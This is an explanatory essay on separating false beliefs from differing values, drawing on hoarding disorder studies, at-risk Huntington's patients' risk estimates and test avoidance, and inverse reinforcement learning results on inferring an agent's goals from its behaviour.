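Clinicians also rate insight, meaning how far a person recognises that her beliefs and behavior around hoarding are a problem. Interviewers in *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* rated insight as good in 50 of 68 patients and poor in 10. These ratings don't measure how many patients have false beliefs. A woman can agree that her kitchen is a problem and still wrongly expect to need every jar in it, while another might get a poor rating because she doesn't care about having a usable kitchen.

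### Which parts of hoarding are beliefs?

In 1996, the psychologists Frost and Hartl proposed what is now the most widely used model of hoarding. As *Hoarding Disorder and Diogenes Syndrome* summarises it, people hoard because they have trouble processing information, form problematic emotional attachments, avoid things they find unpleasant, and hold mistaken beliefs about possessions. A later version by Gordon and colleagues concentrates on three motives. People may fear going without one day, think that discarding something will cause harm or be an irreversible mistake, or be attached to objects they connect with other people.

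Some people clearly keep possessions because of what they expect to happen. If a woman keeps 300 jars because she thinks she will need them, she has made a forecast, and she could check it by counting how many she used last year. If she keeps old newspapers because she doesn't trust her memory, she is predicting that she will forget things, and a simple quiz could test that.

Attachment, a sense of responsibility and a dislike of waste are closer to values than to beliefs. Someone can think it wrong to throw out a working toaster without expecting to use it again. But these motives can also involve false beliefs. A woman who feels she would be abandoning an old coat by discarding it is expressing affection, but she is mistaken if she thinks the coat will suffer.

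Distress at discarding is harder to classify as a wrong belief or a different value. Putting off a decision stops the discomfort, so a person may learn to put off every decision, whatever she expects or values. Or she may avoid discarding things because she predicts that she will feel terrible, and that prediction could be right or wrong.

Suppose she has a spare toaster that she hasn't used for years. Three offers would help to show why she keeps it.

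| Why she keeps the toaster | She sees a record of how seldom she uses spare things | A shop guarantees her a free replacement | A neighbour promises to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects to need it | lets it go | lets it go | keeps it |
| She hates waste | keeps it | keeps it | lets it go |
| She is attached to it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| She can't face deciding | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

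If the toaster broke beyond repair and her sister took it away, the woman who was attached to it would miss it, while the woman who couldn't face deciding whether to keep it would probably be relieved.

Some clutter may not need any of these explanations. *Attitudes to possessions in emerging adults* found that young adults hoarded more if they reported more trouble with executive control, which includes planning and organising, or had stronger negative emotional responses. A person could know that she doesn't need her old magazines, have no wish to keep them, and still never manage to sort them.

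### The reasons people give

According to the therapists' guide *CBT for Hoarding Disorder*, people who hoard mostly give the same kinds of reasons for keeping things as other people do, but they hold the beliefs behind those reasons more intensely. Preston, in *Toward an interdisciplinary science of consumption*, notes that people are most strongly motivated to keep possessions that remind them of their past, a former self or a relationship, which seems true of most households.

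The reasons also vary from person to person. In *What is underneath all that stuff*, 32 adults with serious hoarding problems sorted a long list of beliefs about possessions by how well each one fitted them. The answers fell into four profiles, one of them about expressing identity. The profiles averaged eight people each, so another sample might not produce the same four, but a single explanation is unlikely to fit everybody.

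Psychologists have also linked hoarding to intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing hard to bear. A person who keeps everything does not have to wonder whether she will regret throwing something out. She could do this even if she estimated accurately how likely she was to need each object, so the intolerance looks more like a value than a false belief.

*Impact of Childhood Environmental Unpredictability on Hoarding Behavior* reports an experiment that tested something close to this idea. The researchers made some members of the general public feel that their surroundings were dangerous and unpredictable. These participants then scored 5.31 on a measure of hoarding beliefs, compared with 4.85 for the others, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The two groups were equally aroused emotionally, so the manipulation did more than upset people. But it could have made them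 expect to need things more often, or made them more anxious to be prepared without changing that expectation. The scores also don't show that participants would have thrown less away.

### Does going without make people hoard?

Most of the evidence is against the idea that people who grew up poor hoard more as adults, though rats that went hungry in infancy may do so.

Zortea and colleagues compared three groups of adults in Britain and Ireland. One group hoarded and had been homeless in the past ten years, one hoarded but had never been homeless, and one had been homeless but didn't hoard. Charities, clinicians and other professionals referred the participants, who answered questionnaires about their childhoods and their beliefs about possessions.

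| Average score | Hoarding and homelessness (47 people) | Hoarding only (43) | Homelessness only (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deprivation, as recalled | 18.6 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| Fear of material deprivation | 57.4 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Harm avoidance | 46.1 | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| Attachment disturbance | 58.3 | 49.6 | 29.8 |

Fear of going without was associated with hoarding rather than with recalled early deprivation. Among people who hoarded, those who had been homeless recalled twice as much early deprivation as those who hadn't, but they were not significantly more afraid. People who had only hoarded were more afraid than people who had only been homeless, by about 0.9 standard deviations, even though they recalled no more deprivation. If people expected future hardship in proportion to the hardship they had been through, fear should have risen with deprivation.

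One reason may be that the questionnaire measures fear of deprivation as a motive for hoarding, so a man who is sure he will be poor again but sees no point in saving jars could score low. The groups also differed in sex and age. More than nine in ten of the hoarding-only group were women, compared with about one in five of the homelessness-only group, and the hoarding-only group was 13 years older on average.

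A high score also doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated, because nobody compared the fear with what was likely to happen. A woman who has already lost her home and everything in it may be right to think it could happen again. Hoarding can even make losing a home more likely. Zortea and colleagues cite a large survey in which between 8% and 12% of people with hoarding problems had been evicted or threatened with eviction because of their hoarding.

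Poverty also made little difference in earlier comparisons. Walji and Salkovskis found no evidence that, among people who hoarded, those who remembered early deprivation were more afraid of going without than those who didn't. Both groups were more afraid than people who didn't hoard. *Stressful life events and material deprivation in hoarding disorder* (2011) compared 44 people who hoarded with 17 who had obsessive-compulsive disorder but didn't hoard and 20 with neither problem. Most people in every group had been short of money at some point. About 20% of those who hoarded had lived in inadequate housing, compared with 5% of the group with neither problem, but that 5% was only one person.

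All of these studies relied on memory, and an anxious person may remember her childhood as poorer than it was. *Diagnostic progression to hoarding disorder* avoided part of this problem by following 45 adolescents over time. At the end, 28 still had hoarding symptoms and 17 had none. Family income did not differ significantly between the two groups, but 57% of those with symptoms had been through stressful events, compared with 24% of the others. With so few teenagers, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of income.

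Most hoarding therefore probably doesn't come from expectations learned during real shortages. Those who hoard could still have false expectations, perhaps even less accurate ones. Someone who has never gone short of anything but is sure she soon will has less evidence for her fear than someone who has gone short before.

### Throwing something away to see what happens

Cognitive behavioural therapy for hoarding includes something close to an information test. *A naturalistic study of emotion regulation* (Grisham, 2022) describes how patients practise discarding increasingly valuable possessions and find out whether what they feared happens. A patient might be right that she will need her old radio within a month but wrong that she will be miserable for weeks without it, or the reverse.

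Frost, Ong and colleagues' *Behavioral and Emotional Consequences* reports an experiment on the second sort of prediction. People with and without hoarding disorder decided whether to keep or discard one of their own possessions and a magazine they had just acquired. Those with the disorder expected to feel worse, and for longer, but they discarded about as much as the others. Ong's thesis, *Discarding behavior and habituation of distress in hoarding disorder*, which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that their distress declined over time after discarding. Some of them may therefore have overestimated how long it would last, but confirming this would require comparing each person's forecast with what that person later felt.

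Frost and colleagues taught some participants with hoarding disorder to challenge their reasons for keeping things, and had others only list their thoughts. Listing thoughts worked somewhat better for discarding possessions and for reducing attachment to them. The researchers suggest that the challenges may have provoked resistance. They also found that discarding was unrelated to any decrease in distress or hoarding beliefs.

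But discarding one magazine provides very little information. Suppose a woman thinks she will need one in ten of the things she throws away, and the true figure is one in fifty. She already expects not to need the first object, so she learns almost nothing when she doesn't. If she throws away 30 things and needs none of them, that result is about 13 times as likely under the true rate as under hers. An information test for hoarding probably has to involve dozens of objects, and the patient gets the evidence only after discarding them.

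Pardini, Olivetto and colleagues (2023), in *The experience of leaving a valuable object*, asked 53 people with high hoarding scores and 55 with low scores to leave a treasured possession, such as a photograph, a ring or a lucky charm, at a laboratory for a week. They promised to lock it away untouched and give it back. The high scorers were still more distressed during the week than the low scorers. If they believed the promise, fear of losing the object for good can't easily explain the difference, although some may have wanted the object that week. In both groups the bad feelings eased as the day of return approached. Most participants were students, and none reported serious clutter at home, so patients might react differently.

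We also can't use the information test on people who refuse to take it. Dozier, Young and Camilleri (2020), in *Affective Response During a Sorting Task for Geriatric Hoarding*, visited eight older adults with hoarding disorder and asked them to sort some of their belongings for 15 minutes. Four did not complete the task because they had no desire to discard anything, and one explained, "I want to keep it all." The other four discarded an average of 24 objects each, and their distress fell by an average of 40 points. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the people who wouldn't start.

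### How much therapy helps, and whether beliefs explain it

*Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hoarding Disorder* (2021) pooled 16 studies with 505 patients. Their hoarding symptoms fell by an average of 1.11 standard deviations during treatment, a large effect by the usual conventions. The figure compares patients with themselves before treatment, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Only four studies followed patients afterwards, for six months at most.

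Most patients still have serious symptoms after treatment. An earlier analysis by Tolin and colleagues, which the 2021 review cites, found that only 25% to 43% made a clinically significant improvement. This is compatible with an average improvement of 1.11 standard deviations. On the usual questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 92, Pardini and colleagues give an average of 62 for people who hoard, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The average improvement is therefore about 14 points, which would leave the average patient at 48, well above the cut-off of 39 that they quote for clinical hoarding.

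Changed beliefs seem to account for some of the improvement. *Efficacy and Mediators of a Group Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Hoarding Disorder* (2019) randomly assigned 87 adults to 16 weekly group sessions or a waiting list. The therapy group improved more, and changes in beliefs about saving statistically explained part of the difference. In a study that followed 62 other patients through therapy, changes in these beliefs explained much of the improvement in acquiring, discarding and clutter.

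In a 12-session programme at an outpatient hospital, patients' beliefs about saving generally changed a great deal, but only 4 of the 38 who completed the final assessment made a clinically significant improvement in their hoarding. If false beliefs were the main cause, correcting them should have reduced the hoarding more. However, emptying a house takes longer than changing a belief, so 12 sessions may have been too few to show the full effect.

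The change may not even have been in a belief. Researchers often use the Saving Cognitions Inventory, which has sections on emotional attachment, control, responsibility and memory. A patient's score will fall if she discovers that she can remember a recipe without keeping the cutting, but it will also fall if she comes to care less about her late husband's coats, which is a change in her values. A better measure would compare how many of the objects in a box she expects to use this year with how many she does use.

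Some therapists use acceptance and commitment therapy instead of trying to correct the beliefs. It teaches people to notice an unwelcome thought or feeling without having to act on it. Krafft, Petersen and colleagues (2023) studied an online version with 73 adults and found that people who reacted more rigidly to their thoughts and feelings about possessions tended to have worse hoarding (a correlation of 0.52). This fits the view that avoiding distress matters as much as what people expect to happen, but a correlation can't show whether the rigidity causes the hoarding or the reverse.

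### A use for every object

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that beliefs and values can't be fully separated, because what people care about also lies in how they divide up the possibilities. Her argument challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that a woman's beliefs about her possessions are separate from her values.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "meat or dairy?" She might eat something else if she asked "spicy or not?" instead. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and that part of her still values the old way of life, whereas most people would say she has secular values and an old habit of thought.

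Nobody can plan around every detail of the world, so an agent has to group the possibilities into a manageable set of options and outcomes. For comparison, Aronowitz imagines a robot whose designer has fixed its goal. The designer can work out which grouping would best serve that goal, allowing for the computation it requires. A robot escaping a hedge maze needs only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs to know their height. The grouping just reflects the robot's goal, so there is no reason to call it a value.

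People's groupings have other sources. French speakers watching a film of someone walking tend to mark a new event when the walker changes direction, and German speakers do not, apparently because the two languages describe movement differently. Upbringing and past commitments probably affect groupings too. So a person's groupings can't be inferred from what she now consciously values, but they affect what she does. Aronowitz concludes that they are part of what she values.

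Someone who sees a use for every object may keep too much without having false beliefs or unusual values. Suppose a woman has 200 things on her kitchen table, each worth 0.1 to her, and would value a clear table at 50. She picks up a jar and asks whether it could be useful. It could, and the table would still be covered without it, so by throwing the jar away she would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. She is right to keep it, and the same is true of each of the other objects as long as the rest stay on the table. But if she cleared the whole table, she would lose 20 and gain 50. Her mistake is that she judges each object separately and never considers clearing the whole table.

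On Aronowitz's account, this woman cares about having a table in one way but not in another. She could resolve the conflict by asking a different question, or by deciding that a life without waste is worth more to her than somewhere to eat. The account is attractive because it allows the second option. If she learned the question from a grandmother whose thrift she admires, it seems hasty to treat asking it as a fault in her reasoning.

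Still, the step from "not derived from her conscious values" to "part of her values" seems too quick. French speakers' habit of noticing turns isn't derived from their conscious values either, and nobody would say they care more about turning. A grouping can also preserve an old expectation. "Could this be useful?" is an excellent question where nobody can replace anything, even for someone who would love a clear table. If she learned to ask it there and then moved to a town full of shops, the question may reflect an outdated expectation. Aronowitz accepts that changes in belief can create the same kind of gap, and says she knows of no research on whether people's past values survive in how they now group things.

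Seeing many uses for a possession can also be a forecast of how likely one is to need it. Someone who can think of ten separate uses for a jar, each with a 2% chance of coming up this year, should put the chance of needing it at about 18%, while someone who can think of only one such use should put it at 2%. If the first person really is that inventive, her higher estimate may be accurate.

One could at least ask the woman to choose between having a clear table and keeping the 200 things on it. If she chooses the clear table, and is still glad a month after clearing it, then deciding about each thing separately was keeping her from what she valued more. If she understands the choice and prefers to keep the things, it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

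### Defeated values and unusual ones

Many people who hoard seem to be acting against their own values. Most patients in the interview study recognised that they had a problem, and many people go through months of difficult therapy to change. A woman who decides on reflection to seek help truly prefers to stop, by Harsanyi's criterion for addicts. If she also overestimates how often she will need her jars or how long she will grieve for them, correcting her forecast helps her get what she wants.

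But the diagnosis doesn't require her to want any of this. Impairment is enough, so a woman who is happy in a full house can meet the criteria because she can't sleep in her bedroom. *Psychological mechanism of acceptance and commitment therapy and rational emotive behavior therapy* points out that people in China may regard hoarding as thrift, which is a virtue. It cites research in which about 52% of college students reported some hoarding behavior but only about 4% met the diagnostic criteria. The older adults who wanted to keep it all might also have been right about what would make them happy. Anyone who assumes they miscalculated, because nobody could want so many things, is judging their beliefs by somebody else's values.

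The values of people who hoard don't determine what others have to put up with. According to *Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*, relatives' lives are as impaired as those of the people who hoard. Landlords and neighbours may also have good reason to worry about fire.

A woman who loves everything she owns can also misjudge the risk of fire. Suppose she thinks the papers around her stove have a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching fire this year, when the real chance is 1 in 200. A fire would destroy the things she most wants to keep, so by her own values she needs to know the real risk. An adviser who told her could help her move the papers and clear a path to the door, without asking her to want a tidier house.

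## People at risk of Huntington's disease: beliefs shaped by what one wants

Someone who learns that she will get Huntington's disease can do nothing to prevent it, whereas the woman with papers around her stove can move them once she knows the real risk of fire. Huntington's gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50 and include involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Death follows about 20 years later. Doctors can treat some symptoms, but there is no cure.

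Huntington's disease results from a mutation in a single gene, in which a short stretch of DNA called CAG repeats too many times. People have two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease. Each child of a parent with one faulty copy has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

A blood test, available since 1993, counts the repeats. Nearly everyone with 40 or more will become ill if they live long enough, while people with a normal number won't. A few results fall in between. *Two Decades of Huntington's Disease in Varna, Bulgaria* describes two patients with 38 and 39 repeats who became ill at 60 and 70. For almost everyone else, the test replaces a risk of 50% with one close to 0% or 100%.

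In surveys from 1987, between 59% and 79% of people at risk said they intended to take a test. The American patients' organisation HDSA (2017) reports that in studies from the 1990s and early 2000s, only 5% to 24% took one.

### What people believed as symptoms appeared

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk and had not taken the test. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. About 7% took the test during that time, and about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease* reports a figure of 10% for the same group, which is still low.

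At each visit, an examiner looked for physical signs of the disease and judged how likely the participant was to have it, but did not share this judgment with them. Participants separately rated their own chance of carrying the mutation from 0 to 100. Their average answer was about 40% when they had few signs, and only slightly over 50% when the real chance was close to 100%. When the examiner considered the signs unequivocal, the average answer was 52%, and 11% of people said they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

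The people with few signs may have been roughly right, because the risk falls as someone ages without symptoms. It is about 37% by the early forties, the average age in the study. The striking errors were among people with clear signs.

People who hadn't taken the test also lived much as if they were healthy. The table compares two groups with people who knew they did not carry the mutation, and shows how much more likely each group was to make various changes in a given year. The untested group includes only those with the strongest signs, whose real chance of carrying the mutation was above 90%.

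| Change in the past year | Untested, with strong signs | Sure they carry the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 3.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Divorced | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Made a major financial change | 1.2 | 15.8 |
| Changed their recreation | 1.0 | 11.7 |
| Pregnancy (self or partner, under 40) | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| All five together | 1.9 | 10.2 |

If people's behavior changed in proportion to their risk, the untested group's combined figure would have been about 9 points. The figures for individual choices are less reliable, especially for pregnancy, where the sample was very small. Carriers may have children sooner because they expect shorter lives.

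### When hope is worth the mistakes it causes

Oster and colleagues explain these results with a model from Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005). People enjoy or dread the future before it arrives, so a hopeful belief is pleasant now. But people also act on their beliefs, and false hope leads to worse decisions later. In the model, someone who enjoys expecting to be rich next year must also save as though they will be rich. Taking both effects into account, each person holds the belief that gives them the highest average well-being over their life.

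Suppose a woman's real risk is 50%. Each percentage point she takes off her estimate adds 0.4 units of pleasant anticipation, but planning with an estimate that is *b* points too low loses her *b*²/100 units on average. An error of 10 points gains her 4 units and loses her only 1, because it barely changes her plans. An error of 40 points gains her 16 and loses her 16. Her net gain is largest when the error is 20 points, so she believes her risk is 30%.

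Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people form their beliefs unconsciously, without doing this calculation, and don't know they are biased. A woman might, for example, pay little attention to a twitch in her hand.

Oster and colleagues add the option of a test. Let *p* be the woman's real chance of having the mutation, π the chance she believes, *a*<sub>π</sub> the plan that looks best to her given that belief, and δ how much anticipation matters compared with what happens later. If she doesn't take the test, her well-being is

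$$\delta\,E[u(a_\pi)\mid \pi]+E[u(a_\pi)\mid p]$$

The first term is her anticipation, which depends on her beliefs, and the second is how her life turns out on average, which depends on the real risk.

Suppose being healthy with the right plans is worth 100, being ill with the right plans is worth 0, and having the wrong plans lowers either value by 40. Her real risk is 70%, and δ is 0.5.

| | Anticipation | Average result | Total |
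|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk is 70%, plans for illness | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Believes she is healthy, plans for health | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Takes the test, plans for whatever it shows | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The test would give her the best results, but she is better off overall without it. This depends on how much anticipation matters to her. If δ were 0.3, taking the test would give her 39 and false hope 32, so the test would be worth 7 to her, compared with 5 if her risk were 50%. This difference could explain why people in the study were more likely to take the test as their signs became clearer. However, *Factors related to genetic testing* found that later testing was more strongly linked to behavioral scores, especially for apathy, than to movement scores.

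The simple model also doesn't match the participants' answers very well. Under this model, someone who plans as if she will stay healthy should believe she has no risk, but most people who lived that way put their risk well above zero.

### Why correcting the belief might not help

The pessimistic household gained 8 units a year when it learned the true chance of a shortage. If the woman in the example takes the genetic test, her average result improves by 28, but she loses 35 in anticipation. An information test would show that her plans depended on a false belief, but not that learning the truth made her better off.

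An at-risk person's belief and her values are hard to judge separately, because she gets utility from the belief itself. Correcting the belief takes away something she values, even though nobody has tried to change her values.

A partial correction could be even worse. If an adviser persuaded her that her risk was 70% and she still didn't take the test, she would end up with 27, less than with either false hope or the test.

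### Are they avoiding the test or fooling themselves?

People can avoid a test without believing anything false. Suppose a man correctly puts his risk at 50% and feels 20 units of dread. He would feel none if he knew he would stay healthy and 60 if he knew he would become ill. The test would raise his average dread from 20 to 30, so he would rather not know.

This fits the reasons people gave. When they joined the study, 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test, while 20% said its financial cost was. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), the two main reasons among 733 of the participants were that there was no effective cure and that they could never undo the knowledge. They were also optimistic that better treatments would arrive within ten years.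 Waiting can be sensible then, since they could take the test later.

In another study, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms later took the test, although it could tell them little they didn't already know. Some probably wanted proof for disability claims. But they also had less hope to lose, which might have made them more willing to take it.

A wish not to know probably explains much of the avoidance. It doesn't explain why people with unequivocal signs put their risk at 52%, unless they hadn't noticed the signs. Oster and colleagues allow for this by using data on how often people who know they have the mutation notice their symptoms, but those people probably watch themselves more closely. If only one in ten of the untested people noticed signs that made the disease 99% likely, and the rest still put their risk at 50%, the average answer would be about 55%. It seems unlikely that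 so few would notice unequivocal signs, but Huntington's disease often makes people less aware of their own symptoms. For the people with the clearest signs, not noticing them may be the most serious alternative explanation to wishful thinking.

Participants could also have updated slowly, like the households with heavy priors. A sign that is ten times as likely in carriers as in non-carriers should raise a risk of 50% to 91%, and someone who ends up at 52% has treated it as almost no evidence. But a slow learner should respond slowly to good news too. Researchers could check whether people lower their estimates as they pass through their forties without symptoms, when the real risk falls from about 37% to 24% and then to 12%. If hope is responsible, their estimates should fall faster with this good news than they rise with symptoms.

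The answers may not have been estimates. As with questions about lifespan, 50% may have meant "I don't know", and 0% may have meant "I don't want to think about it". Leaving out everyone who answered 50% hardly changed the averages, but that doesn't rule out that people answered 0% to avoid the subject. People's plans were as hopeful as their answers, which is better evidence that the answers were estimates.

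Even those plans don't prove that they held false beliefs. Someone who accurately put her risk at 90% might still plan for health if retiring too early would be much worse than retiring too late. Oster and colleagues calculate that retiring too early would have to be at least nine times as bad. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the answers were evenly split. This makes a ninefold difference seem unlikely, although the researchers didn't ask how much worse one mistake would be, and people facing the disease might answer differently.

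### Wishful thinking about electric shocks

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, point out that the Huntington's study can't show whether hope caused the optimism, because nobody varied people's reasons to be hopeful. Engelmann and colleagues varied them in a series of experiments. In the first, 60 people briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted one way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock, whatever they answered. They could win money for correct answers, so they had no financial reason to give a hopeful one.

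Participants identified the pattern correctly 72.3% of the time when it was harmless and 68.6% when it could bring a shock. When other participants faced a loss of money instead, the gap was about 17 percentage points. The bias was also larger when the pattern was harder to identify. These results are good evidence that fear can make people see what they hope to see, though small errors about brief, ambiguous images are very different from a woman overlooking years of symptoms.

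The evidence that people balance the benefits of hope against its harms is much weaker. In the earlier example, doubling the harm from bad planning would halve the error that is best for the woman, from 20 points to 10. But in the first three experiments, raising the reward for accuracy by as much as 200 times did not reduce the bias. In the fourth, participants could take their time and count coloured dots, and higher rewards did reduce the bias among those who worked harder. Better evidence seems to have limited their wishful thinking more than the higher stakes did. Increasing the possible loss from 10 pence to 5 pounds had no statistically significant effect.

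Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking, and even some pessimism, when people stood to gain money. Earlier experiments, which mostly involved gains, had produced mixed results. A 2007 review they cite found that people tended to predict the outcomes they wanted, but found no such bias in their probability estimates. Rewards for accuracy may not remove optimism outside the laboratory either. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The bettors may be hopeful, or they may not know how often people give up.

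### Can a false belief be good for the person who holds it?

Someone with unequivocal signs of Huntington's disease who says she has no chance of carrying the mutation is wrong, even if the belief comforts her. If she ignored the signs because she didn't want to see them, her reasoning is also at fault, and Hume would blame her judgement and not her wish to be healthy.

She may still be doing well by her own values. Oster and colleagues go further and say that people who avoid the test aren't making a mistake, so doctors should be wary of revealing the result by accident. But this conclusion depends on people holding the beliefs that are best for them. If people's hopes change little when being wrong would do more harm, as the experiments suggest, some people will hold false beliefs that harm them more than the comfort helps.

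Evidence about how people feel after the test is mixed. *Factors related to genetic testing* reports that 56% of those who tested negative for the mutation became less depressed, while for 64% of those who tested positive, depression stayed the same or got worse. Another study, cited in *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, found no significant difference in well-being between people at risk and those who had pursued testing. If that is right, hope may be worth less than the example assumes. But the people who choose to take the test may be those best able to cope with the result.

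Harsanyi's standard of informed preferences is hard to apply here. Fully informing the woman would mean telling her the result, and then she could no longer choose not to know it. If she has thought about it beforehand and says she doesn't want to know, that is a good reason not to press her. But it doesn't show that she would approve of believing she is healthy despite clear signs of the disease. She couldn't seriously consider whether that belief was false without beginning to doubt it.

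She probably also cares about more than her own comfort. If she has the mutation, each of her children has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and her partner may one day have to care for her. The more she cares about their plans, the worse her false hope is by her own standard.

An adviser could still help her prepare without making her take the test. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, planning for illness would mean giving up some hope, because her plans have to match her beliefs. Real people are often less consistent. Many write a will without dwelling on their own death, and a woman who hopes she is healthy could likewise save money for care.

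## Inferring the goals of an agent that plans badly

An observer who can't question someone or correct her beliefs might still hope to work out what she wants by watching her long enough. Two fields study this problem. Structural econometrics, a branch of economics, infers people's preferences from their choices to predict how they would respond to something new, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers the goal behind human behavior so that a computer can pursue it too. Researchers have applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer.

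*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently developed almost the same mathematics. Both fields also face the difficulty that many different goals can explain the same behavior.

### Why watching for longer may not help

In both fields, the agent moves through a series of states. In each state *s* she takes an action *a*, which brings her a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and she believes that it will lead to the next state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much less she cares about a reward for each step she has to wait. She tries to get the highest expected value of

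$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

The rewards serve as a utility function spread over time. The observer sees only the agent's policy, which is how often she takes each action in each state.

Suppose a household's cellar can be full or empty and its last harvest can have been good or bad. In each of these four states, the household either stores food or doesn't, so its policy consists of four numbers, the probability of storing food in each state. The policy depends on 33 unknowns. Eight are rewards, one for each action in each state. Another 24 are the household's beliefs about what happens next, because each of the eight combinations of state and action needs three probabilities to cover the four possible next states. The last is the discount factor. Watching the household for longer would make the estimates of the four numbers more precise, but it wouldn't provide enough information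 to determine the 33 unknowns.

Knowing the beliefs and the discount factor isn't enough either. Let *h* be any function that gives each state a number. The agent behaves in exactly the same way if we replace her rewards with

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

The new rewards add a bonus for the state she expects to reach next, then subtract it once she is there. All the bonuses cancel except the −*h* for her starting state, which she can't affect. Every plan's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

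The choice between these rewards matters once circumstances change. Suppose filling its cellar costs a household 10 in autumn and saves it 15 on average in winter, and the household discounts winter by a factor of 0.9. One observer says that storing is worth 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 to the household. Another says that the household enjoys filling the cellar, which makes storing worth 8 in autumn even after the cost, but hates having a full cellar in winter, which takes 20 off the saving. Storing is then worth 8 + 0.9 × (15 − 20) = 3.5, so both observers predict that the household will store.

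Then mice arrive, and everyone knows they will empty half of all cellars before winter. The first observer calculates 0.9 × 7.5 − 10 = −3.25 and predicts that the household will stop. The second calculates 8 + 0.9 × (7.5 − 10) = 5.75 and predicts that it will continue.

Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the reward is set to zero from the point where a reader gives up on a story. If the observer already knows the household's beliefs and discount factor, fixing the reward of not storing leaves four unknown rewards to match the four numbers in its policy. However, the model will fit the household's past choices perfectly even if the fixed rewards are wrong, and its predictions may then fail.

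### An observer who assumes that beliefs are correct

Researchers usually specify agents' beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from records of what happened and treat them as the agent's beliefs. Some newer methods learn directly from the records without estimating any probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods make the same assumption implicitly.

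The pessimistic household believes that the chance of a shortage is 0.15, counts a shortage as a loss of 100, and pays 10 a year for a store. An observer who assumes that it knows the true chance, 0.02, and stores only to avoid shortages will badly misjudge its values. He will reason that 0.02 times the loss must be more than 10, so the household must count a shortage as a loss of more than 500. If he also sees it stop storing when the price passes 15, he will settle on 750, and his description will fit the averse household instead.

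His description fits every choice the household has made, but it would lead him to a wrong prediction if the town published the true figure and the household believed it. He would expect no change, because he thinks the household already knew the figure, but the household would stop storing.

He would also give the household bad advice. If a neighbouring town offered to supply food in any shortage for 8 a year, he would recommend the deal, because he thinks the protection is worth 15 to the household. Once informed, the household would value it at 2. He wouldn't discover his mistake by watching more autumns, as long as the household's belief stayed the same.

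### Every policy fits a rational agent, a perverse one and an indifferent one

So far the observer has assumed that the agent plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goal, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and bad reasoning. To make the inference as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit if together they produce that policy.

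Three pairs fit any policy at all. Here they are for the household:

| | Goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for doing what the household does in that situation, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 for doing what the household does in that situation, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | ignores the goal and does what the household does |

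Each pair produces exactly the household's behavior, which is all the proof requires. Because the indifferent planner ignores its goal, it can be paired with any other goal and produce the same behavior, so the household's policy is compatible with every goal. An assistant who wanted to help the household would also have no safe option. Whatever the assistant did, it would fall short on some goal by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

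These explanations seem contrived, and we would normally prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show in three steps that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its goal gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
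2. Each of the three contrived pairs needs only a few more instructions once we have the policy. For the indifferent pair, these amount to "ignore the goal and follow the policy".
3. Each contrived pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

Reversing both the goal and the planner in the true pair gives an equally troublesome explanation of the household's behaviour. If the household dreads shortages and plans sensibly, the reversed pair describes one that longs for shortages and always picks the plan that serves that goal worst. This explanation predicts the same choice in every situation and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. An assistant who accepted it might empty the cellar in an attempt to help.

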